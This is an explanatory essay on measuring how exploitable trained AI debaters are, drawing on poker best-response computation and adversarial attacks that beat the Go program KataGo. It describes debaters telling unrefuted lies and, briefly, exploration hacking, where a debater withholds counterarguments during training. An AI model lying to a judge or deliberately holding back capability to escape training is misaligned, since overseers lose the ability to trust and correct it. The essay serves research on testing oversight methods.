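# Estimating the exploitability of trained AI debaters with best-response attackers

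## The debate game and what self-play leaves untested

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot judge unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines the reward they are trained to maximise. The hope is that lying will lose debates, because an opponent of equal ability has a strong incentive to expose the lie. A given pair of trained debaters may still fail to do so. Researchers could test for this using exploitability, a measure from computer poker of roughly how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy. They would stop training the debaters and train a new opponent, the attacker, to find false claims that the debaters fail to refute.

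Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, laid out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

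The debaters choose their own answers at step two. They may give the same answer and compete over who defends it better. After training, developers can stop at step two and take the answer, so users would normally receive an answer that no opponent had attacked. The debates matter because they shape what the system learns to answer.

In the paper's running example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer and therefore better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Bob's last statement is a refutation, meaning that it leads the judge to reject a claim that would otherwise have won the debate. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

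The judge in this example never hears about beaches, air fares or Hawaii. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge trusts the rest of the tree, assuming that a strong opponent would have taken any branch that exposed a flaw. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a won debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was raising the relevant criticisms, so a transcript alone shouldn't convince anyone.

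### The central claim and the training method

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. The claim is about optimal play, the best available lie against the best available reply, and does not describe how a particular neural network will respond to a lie.

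The paper's one machine experiment illustrates the distinction. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, received only the six pixels that the players chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search procedure with full access to the judge, rather than trained debaters, picked every pixel, running 10,000 simulated continuations per move. It tried all nine possible lies for each image, and if any of them succeeded, the image counted as a win for the liar. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images, whereas the judge alone identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. This is decent evidence for the central claim in a toy game because the search came close to optimal play and tried every lie, neither of which is assured with trained debaters.

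Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when each throws the three shapes at random and equally often. A strategy in debate is a debater's whole way of arguing, across all questions, so at equilibrium neither debater could raise its expected reward by arguing differently.

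They also hope that training can get close to such a point through self-play, in which a system plays against current or past copies of itself. Self-play automatically supplies opponents of suitable difficulty, because a beginner needs only to beat another beginner, and each improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. Current work still uses self-play. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one language model in both roles, with a reward of *r* in one role and 1 − *r* in the other. The judge is a weaker model that stays fixed throughout training.

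Alice and Bob share one set of weights so that neither is stronger than the other. Irving and colleagues point out that if Alice were much stronger, she might be able to lie in ways that Bob could not refute. But shared weights also guarantee that the two have the same gaps, so neither can find a refutation that the other misses.

Nothing guarantees that self-play closes those gaps. Amodei and Irving granted this in the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), where they wrote that self-play had worked well in Go and other games but that they had no theoretical guarantee of optimal play or of correct statements. The difficulty is general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace it to an assumption built into self-play, that a new version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier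 ones. The assumption holds in what they call transitive games, where every player *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and the result of *v* against *w* depends only on the difference:

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

No single rating can rank strategies in rock-paper-scissors. A self-play learner that always throws rock switches to always throwing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, but the learner ends up no better than when it started. Irving and colleagues describe how a similar cycle could occur in debate. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point lies out. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping a pool of old opponents in the training mix can break such cycles, but not reliably.

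### A lie that neither debater can refute

An invented example shows how such a gap can stay hidden. The question is whether 2047 is prime. It isn't, because 23 × 89 = 2047. The judge can check a multiplication but has no time to search for factors.

Alice answers that 2047 is prime, and Bob answers that it is not. Alice argues that 2047 equals 2¹¹ − 1, that 11 is prime, and that the smaller prime exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 3, 7, 31 and 127, all of which are prime. Bob objects that four cases don't make a proof. He is right, but so far the judge has a neat pattern on one side and a complaint on the other. Alice then invites Bob to name a factor. Bob has none to name, repeats his objection, and loses. The single statement "23 times 89" would have reversed the verdict, and in all of training neither debater ever made it. (A real language model would find these factors without trouble. The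 number stands in for any false claim whose refutation is short and easy to check but hard to hit upon.)

Alice's claim is an unrefuted lie: it wins because the opponent does not produce a refutation. The lie works just as well for Bob when he tells it. Suppose that a share *k* of all questions allows a lie of this sort, that the debater in the first seat always tells it, and that the two swap seats after every debate. On those questions each debater wins every time it sits first and loses every time it sits second. On the other questions they are equals. Alice's overall win rate is then

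*k* · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) + (1 − *k*) · ½ = ½

and *k* has dropped out. The debaters might be lying successfully on one question in a hundred or on nine in ten, and the record between them would be even in both cases.

A developer could do somewhat better by splitting the results by seat. The first seat wins (1 + *k*)/2 of the time, which is 55% when *k* is 0.1, and Irving and colleagues note that developers can measure a first-mover advantage. But a first-mover advantage might have a harmless cause. The advantage can also disappear while the lie remains. Once Bob has learned that denying Alice's claim loses, his best move is to say "prime" as well. The judge then chooses between two identical wrong answers based on how well they are presented, and each seat wins about half the debates.

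Further training of the same kind may not help. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of statements that the model tried and that earned a reward, so a reply the model never tries keeps a probability close to zero. Rewards level off and training looks finished. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two explanations for such a plateau. Training may have reached a local equilibrium, where nothing near the debaters' present behaviour would earn them more, or an approximate global equilibrium, where hardly anything at all would. They accept shrinking returns from training as evidence for a local equilibrium, but they regard the step from there to a global one as a major gap in their argument. Their main worry about that step is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during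 training so that the training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might be able to produce a good counterargument but withhold it, which from the outside looks the same as never having learned it.

In another version of the 2047 case, neither debater tells the lie during training. If both settle early on the right answer and neither has to defend it against a confident opponent, the training transcripts contain nothing false. A person could read every transcript and find no sign that the lie would win if a debater told it.

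The average reward might be more informative in some asymmetric protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) argues that the first player's expected payoff in its proposed game shows whether training has succeeded, but the argument depends on a training method that converges to equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* describes an attempt to train debaters on that protocol in which they settled into degenerate strategies.

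### Matched, strong, and beatable

An even record between two debaters shows that they are evenly matched, but not that they debate well or that nobody could beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who always throw rock draw every game, yet anyone who throws paper beats either of them every time.

An agent's strength is how well it does against a range of opponents. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes head-to-head results, and statistics based on them such as Elo ratings, as the usual measure in games like chess and Go. A high rating is informative, but it depends on who took part. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament where everyone plays rock or paper, paper looks like the best strategy until someone enters with scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues write that when training agents, "It is not enough to beat the agents you know". Developers also have to generate opponents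 that behave in ways they haven't seen.

Go provides the best-known case of a strong player that an unexpected opponent could beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, a Go program, running at settings where it plays better than any human. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games. They did not do it by playing Go well; they lured KataGo into serious blunders, by a method simple enough that human experts could learn it and win too. This ought to give some pause, since the success of self-play in Go is one of the reasons that Irving and colleagues give for optimism about debate. (The properties come apart in the other direction as well. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random in equal parts loses to nobody on average, but only breaks even against the worst player in the room.)

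A weakness that no opponent ever finds does little or no harm in a board game, but it can do harm in debate, where the opponent's job is to keep the answers honest. Wherever the opponent cannot refute a lie, training rewards the answering debater for telling it, and users eventually get that answer. So in debate, whether any opponent could win matters much more than the rating.

A direct way to investigate is to freeze the debaters' weights, keep the same judge, and train a new system only to beat them. Unlike in further self-play, the debaters don't change, and the new system doesn't need to guard against being exploited itself. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) draws the same contrast for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly trained against changing versions of itself, while the agents meant to exploit it trained against one fixed copy. Buhl and colleagues list a version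 for debate among their early ideas for detecting exploration hacking. They would hold Alice's policy constant, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

The difficulty of the attacker's task depends on which side it argues. If the frozen debater claims that 2047 is prime and the attacker has to oppose the claim, the attacker must find the factorization 23 × 89, which the debater failed to find during training. If the attacker makes the claim and the frozen debater has to oppose it, the attacker doesn't need to know the factors, because it only has to try the false claim, win, and repeat it.

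## Exploitability as poker researchers define it

By 2011, poker researchers could run this kind of test exactly. They took a program with a fixed strategy, computed the best possible play against it, and reported how much that play would win. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues defined the terms for two-player games in which the players may hide information from each other in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011).

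A strategy σ gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. A situation covers only what that player can see, which in poker is their own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. The expected payoff *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂) is what player 1 earns on average by using σ₁ when player 2 uses σ₂. In a zero-sum game, *u*₂ = −*u*₁.

A best response to σ₁ is a strategy that earns player 2 the most against it:

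*b*₂(σ₁) = argmax over σ₂ of *u*₂(σ₁, σ₂)

The game value is what a player earns when both sides play optimally. For player 1, it is the payoff of the strategy whose worst case is least bad:

*v*₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Player 2's value is *v*₂ = −*v*₁. The exploitability of σ₁ is how far it falls short of the game value when it meets its best response:

ε₁(σ₁) = *v*₁ − *u*₁(σ₁, *b*₂(σ₁))

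The exploitability of σ₁ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ₁ is optimal. Subtracting the game value matters when one seat is better than the other, because a player who loses from the worse seat may still be playing optimally.

Unfortunately, finding the game value is generally as hard as solving the game. Researchers get around this by testing a strategy for each seat and adding the results. Since *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 0, the game values cancel:

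ε₁(σ₁) + ε₂(σ₂) = *u*₂(σ₁, *b*₂(σ₁)) + *u*₁(*b*₁(σ₂), σ₂)

In *OpenSpiel*, the guide to a software library for games research, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) call this sum NashConv and reserve "exploitability" for half of it, the average over the two seats. If the payoffs sum to a constant *k* instead of zero, as when a win scores 1 and a loss 0, they subtract *k* from the right-hand side before halving.

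Papers use both the sum and the average, and they don't always name them the same way. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports the sum as NashConv, while *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls the same sum exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the average, which they describe as the expected return of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. Two papers can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same strategies. The poker figures below are averages.

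### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always throws the same shape does as follows:

| Opponent always throws | Wins | Losses | Ties | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
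| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, because an opponent who mixes shapes earns a weighted average of the three payoffs, which can't exceed the largest of them. The game value is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always throw rock tie every game, but each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game, and their NashConv is 2. A player who picks each shape with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but the results of playing the rock-heavy player above would not show which of the two is less exploitable, no matter how many games they played.

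The best response isn't itself a good strategy. Always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 points a game against the rock-heavy player but loses one point a game to a player who always plays scissors.

### Why tournaments were not enough

Starting in 2006, poker programs played each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. One event was heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards, the players share up to five more, and there are four rounds of betting. The players take turns posting the blinds, forced bets that start the pot.

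Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, written mbb/g or mb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 mbb as the small blind, or 750 mbb/g on average. A strong human professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/g.

Poker programs can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a competition's ranking depends on which programs entered. Johanson and colleagues obtained several of the programs entered in the 2010 competition and calculated the exact exploitability of each. The table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, which had ranked first.

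| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, but neither version could beat it. PULPO's design accepted higher exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents. This helped it win the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against the field, although a specialist could have taken 399 mbb/g from it, about eight times the professional's target.

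These are worst-case figures. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance was unlikely to win that much. Exploitability also doesn't measure skill. *Approximate exploitability* gives the example of a strong chess program that one clever line of play would beat. That program is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time.

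### Computing an exact best response

The best responder can't see the frozen player's cards, but it knows that player's strategy, so it can work out how likely each hidden hand is from what the player has done so far.

Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, is small enough to do by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the best responder holds the queen and passes, and the frozen player then bets one chip. The frozen player's strategy is to bet every time with the king and half the time with the jack. Before the bet, the two cards were equally likely. The weight on the king is now ½ × 1 = ½, and the weight on the jack is ½ × ½ = ¼. Folding costs one chip either way, while calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack:

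fold: ½ · (−1) + ¼ · (−1) = −0.75

call: ½ · (−2) + ¼ · (+2) = −0.5

So the best response calls. If the frozen player bluffed with the jack only one time in five, the jack's weight would be 1/10, folding would be worth −0.6 and calling −0.8, and the best response would fold. The responder can't see which card the frozen player holds, so it must make the same choice against both. If the calculation let the responder choose separately for each card, it would fold to the king and call the jack. No legal opponent could do this, so the result would overstate the frozen player's exploitability.

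Johanson and colleagues call these weights reach probabilities. In a larger game, the algorithm walks down the whole tree of possible deals and bets, multiplying the probabilities as it goes. Wherever a game ends, it multiplies the payoff by the weight of each hand the opponent might hold and adds up the results. On the way back up, it keeps the highest value at each of the responder's decisions and adds the branches at the opponent's decisions and at deals. The total at the top is the value of the best response. The algorithm does this once for each seat.

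This visits every state only once, but limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states by Johanson and colleagues' count. At three billion states a second, one pass would take ten years. They sped it up in four ways, none of which makes the answer less exact:

- They walked a much smaller tree that contains only public events, the bets and the shared cards, and carried the values for all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) along together. The algorithm then looks up the frozen strategy once where it had previously done so for each of the responder's hands. They estimated a 110-fold gain from this.
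- At the end of a game only the ranking of the hands matters. Sorting them replaces comparing every pair, which made this step 7.7 times faster.
- Suits are interchangeable until the cards on the table distinguish them. Treating equivalent deals as one shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5.
- The tree splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve independently.

The whole calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Exact calculation is now quick for games millions of times smaller. Rudolph and colleagues released code that takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with up to 29 billion states.

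Johanson and colleagues could also now check whether more training made a program less exploitable. Most competitors trained on a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, then played the resulting strategy in the full game. As training continued, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Measuring exploitability only in the simplified game would have missed this rise. The researchers compared the pattern to overfitting, where a system keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on anything else.

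### Solving limit hold'em

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) presented a strategy so close to optimal that they considered the game essentially solved. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, which they verified with the accelerated best-response calculation. Computing the strategy took 900 core-years.

Their threshold for "essentially solved" was about 1 mbb/g, and they derived it from a human lifetime. Imagine someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the average over a lifetime is uncertain by

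1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

where 1.64 standard deviations is the cutoff for 95% confidence. Below roughly that level, even a lifetime of perfect exploitation wouldn't reliably distinguish the strategy from an exact solution.

The same calculation gave bounds on the game value. As dealer, Cepheus earns at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent. When Cepheus plays the other seat, no dealer can earn more than 89.7 mbb/g against it. The value of being dealer lies between these two bounds, so the dealer has an advantage. The gap of 2.0 mbb/g between the bounds is Cepheus's NashConv, and half of it is the reported exploitability, up to rounding.

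Cepheus also gave researchers a nearly perfect opponent for older programs, but matches against it were a poor way to detect their weaknesses. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played it against several generations of their own earlier programs, with a million pairs of games each for most of them. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus, less than the 22.5 mbb/g that the 2008 version lost. But Hyperborean's exploitability had risen from 267 to 441 mbb/g between those versions, because its designers had switched to a training shortcut with no guarantee about the worst case.

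This makes sense because Cepheus is designed to play an optimal strategy, one that nobody can beat by much, and not to find or punish a particular opponent's mistakes. Finding the mistakes in a frozen strategy takes an opponent that targets it. Ordinary matches are also noisy. Bowling and colleagues note that 100,000 games without paired deals leave an uncertainty of 31 mbb/g, which is larger than the margin by which Cepheus beat almost all of the older programs.

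### What the exact method needs

The method works in limit hold'em because the game tree is small enough to search in full, the rules specify every legal action (at most fold, call or raise), and the payoff follows directly from the cards and the bets. The researchers can also look up what the frozen program would do in any situation, including ones that would never come up in an ordinary match.

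A game's size alone can make its players' exploitability impractical to compute exactly. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, the rules and payoffs are clear, but a player may have thousands of options at a single decision, and the game can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) could therefore compute only a lower bound, using an approximate best-response opponent that takes little computation. They still found that leading programs separated by tiny fractions of a blind per hand were each exploitable for several blinds per hand.

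The game tree is far larger for free text than for poker. If a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from 50,000 possibilities, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible opening statements of 200 tokens. A length limit keeps the tree finite, but this helps little in practice. One part of the poker method still applies, because researchers with access to a frozen model can read the probability it gives to each next token.

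Computing the payoff is a separate obstacle. In poker a few lines of code determine who wins, but in debate a judge has to read the finished transcript. A human judge can read only so many, and might decide differently on another day. A fixed AI judge can read more, but debate has no known symmetry like poker's interchangeable suits that would let one verdict stand in for millions of others, and changing a single word may change who wins.

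## Estimating exploitability when the game is too large to search

When a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers can build an opponent, have it play against the frozen strategy many times, and measure its average winnings. If that average is higher than the game value, the frozen strategy is exploitable by at least the difference. This holds even if the opponent isn't the best possible one, or even a good player in general.

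The proof takes one line. Let τ be any strategy for player 2, the attacker. Then

*u*₂(σ₁, τ) − *v*₂ ≤ max over σ₂ of *u*₂(σ₁, σ₂) − *v*₂ = ε₁(σ₁)

The inequality holds because the maximum is over a set of strategies that includes τ. The equality is the earlier definition of exploitability, written from player 2's side. So whatever an attacker earns above the game value is a lower bound on exploitability.

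The player who throws rock half the time has an exploitability of 0.25. An attacker who throws paper 60% of the time and scissors 40% wins an average of 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 points a game. This shows that the player's exploitability is at least 0.05, which is only a fifth of the true value. An attacker who always throws scissors loses an average of 0.25 points a game, which gives no useful lower bound because exploitability is never negative.

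The attacker can study the frozen strategy for any length of time, but the bound holds only if the attacker follows the rules during play, can't see hidden cards, and faces the same strategy in every game. Researchers measure winnings over a limited number of games, so the bound has a margin of error. They also need to know the game value, which often follows from symmetry. If every game ends in a win or a loss and the players take each seat equally often, the value is a 50% win rate. An attacker that wins 90% of such games shows an exploitability of at least 40 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

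Freezing the opponent also makes an attacker easier to train. A frozen opponent's moves are another source of chance with fixed odds, like the deal of the cards. The attacker therefore faces a single-agent problem, and *Approximate exploitability* notes that an optimal solution to this problem is exactly a best response. Standard reinforcement learning can search for that solution but isn't guaranteed to find it in the time available.

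### Looking one action ahead in no-limit poker

The low-compute attacker that Lisý and Bowling built for no-limit hold'em uses a method called local best response. It calculates exactly how likely the frozen program is to hold each hand, using the same reweighting as in the Kuhn poker example.

An exact best response would now have to consider every way the rest of the game could go. Local best response makes a drastic simplification. It assumes that the program may fold straight after the attacker's next action, and that otherwise nobody bets again. The attacker then only needs its chance of having the better hand at the end, which it finds by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards. If folding is worth 0, the other options are worth

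call: *w* · *P* − (1 − *w*) · *c*

bet *a*: *f* · *P* + (1 − *f*) · [*w*′ · (*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*′) · (*c* + *a*)]

Here *P* is the pot, *c* is the cost of calling, and *w* is the attacker's chance of winning. The program folds to the bet with probability *f*, and *w*′ is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The attacker picks the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than 0.

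Suppose the pot holds 4 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 55% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. If a bet of 4 would make the program fold 40% of the time, and the attacker would win 45% of the time against the rest, the bet is worth

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 8 − 0.55 × 4) = 2.44

and the attacker bets.

Lisý and Bowling tried this on the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1, and on two older entries from the University of Alberta. The table shows the most the attacker won from each program under any setting they tried, alongside how much a player loses by folding every hand.

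| Frozen strategy | Loss (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Fold every hand | 750 |
| Act1 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |

Against its worst opponent, each of these programs would lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but the attacker won less from Act1. (Both figures are lower bounds, so the true order could still be the other way round.)

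The attacker also helped to locate the weakness. When Lisý and Bowling limited it to a few standard actions that the programs' training almost always included, it still won about 4,000 mbb/g from Slumbot and from both versions of Hyperborean. Most of the loss therefore came from the way the programs treat similar hands as identical, rather than from unfamiliar bet sizes.

Local best response is greedy, which can greatly reduce its winnings. Against a player who always calls, the best plan is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything with the better hand, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, so it sometimes loses because of later cards, and it earns only 34. When Lisý and Bowling stopped it from betting in the first two rounds, it earned 49. The same restriction had a larger proportional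 effect against real programs. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, the attacker won 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait.

In one of Lisý and Bowling's tests, local best response lost to a large bot that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. In a version of the game limited to those sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb/g, whereas a full best response wins 90. With more bet sizes and an enforced wait, local best response won 2,403 mbb/g from the same bot. The −536 result alone could have made the bot look nearly perfect.

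### Adding search and a learned value function

Poker researchers later used local best response on stronger programs, as in *DeepStack* (2017), but its assumption that nobody bets again only makes sense in poker. In the final version of *Approximate exploitability*, published in 2022, a team from DeepMind and the University of Alberta replaced that assumption with something an attacker can learn in any two-player zero-sum game where a computer can track what the opponent might be hiding. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations.

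At each decision, the attacker repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. It samples the opponent's hidden information, such as a poker hand, with the exact probabilities that the frozen policy and the play so far imply.
2. It simulates the game from there. On its own turns it favours moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns it draws a move from the frozen policy.
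3. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the attacker's expected result from that position.
4. The attacker updates its record of every move along the path.

It then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*. The second pulls the network's move probabilities *p* towards π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last penalizes large weights. A better network improves the next search, which then produces better training examples.

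Earlier forms of this search did not sample hidden information according to the opponent's actual behaviour. They could beat weak opponents, but they would not have reached an exact best response even with unlimited simulations.

The team first tested ISMCTS-BR on games where they could compute exact exploitability. In seven small games, including cut-down versions of Scotland Yard, they froze rough approximations of an equilibrium strategy, and ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability, measured as NashConv. In limit hold'em, it found 7,960 of a possible 8,800 mbb/g against a player who acts at random, while local best response found 5,690. Against a player who always calls, local best response found slightly more (2,310 versus 2,270, of a possible 2,330), because that player behaves just as local best response assumes.

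These results are encouraging, but the opponents were mostly weak. The team also warns that percentages become unreliable as a strategy's exploitability approaches zero, since even a tiny shortfall is then a large percentage.

In no-limit hold'em, where the true exploitability is unknown, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g from a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016. That is more than the 522 and 763 that local best response won from the original when it could act freely from the first round, but less than a third of the 4,020 it won when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until a later round to act freely. A general learning algorithm with a large computing budget therefore won much less than a simple rule with one piece of poker knowledge added. Since both results are valid lower bounds, the larger one is the better estimate.

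The Go experiments show how much an estimate can depend on the attacker's training. The team trained two programs with AlphaZero, which combines self-play with tree search, and then froze them. The programs differed only in how their value networks learned. One beat the other in about three quarters of their games but was more exploitable. ISMCTS-BR won roughly 40% of games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker one. Both figures are below one half, so on their own they would not show that either program is exploitable.

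The team then changed only how the attacker learned. The attacker practised against AlphaZero running one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. They report that this raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, reading the same graph, put it at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. On either reading, a frozen program that had seemed safe lost most of its games against this attacker.

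A learned attacker also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a small research game, the team trained an attacker against two fixed opponents, one that always folds and one that plays a rough equilibrium strategy. Their exploitabilities are nearly the same, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the equilibrium strategy.

### Training an attacker against a superhuman Go program

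Wang and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time and used it against KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their attacker repeatedly played a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not copy it. While searching, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The attacker started with random weights, so it would almost always have lost to the finished program. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo, whose developer had released its whole training history. They switched to a later version each time the attacker was winning often enough, then gradually increased KataGo's search. The attacker could also learn from lost games, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting which player will own each point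 on the board at the end of the game.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo trained with, territory that still contains enemy stones doesn't count, so the attacker won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

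Running the attack again on the patched program produced an attacker with a different strategy. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The strategy also works against unpatched KataGo, as the table shows.

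| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches ten million, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe from the attacker. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move, and searching more didn't improve its results.

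The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues wanted this kind of result. An attacker that simply played better Go than KataGo would also have given a valid lower bound on exploitability, but it wouldn't have revealed a specific blind spot. To rule out that the attacker was simply stronger, they tracked the compute used for the attack, which came to about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

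An expert player on the team used the ring trick to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

### Defences that stopped only the old attackers

Once the weakness was public, KataGo's developer began to train against it, and from December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

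Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new attackers against each. The first was already in use by KataGo's developer and had been running for more than a year. For the second, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, to address the suspicion that KataGo was vulnerable because of its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches.

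| Defence | New attacker's method | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
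| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker induces KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The other successful attacks were variations on the ring that a human defender would barely notice were different.

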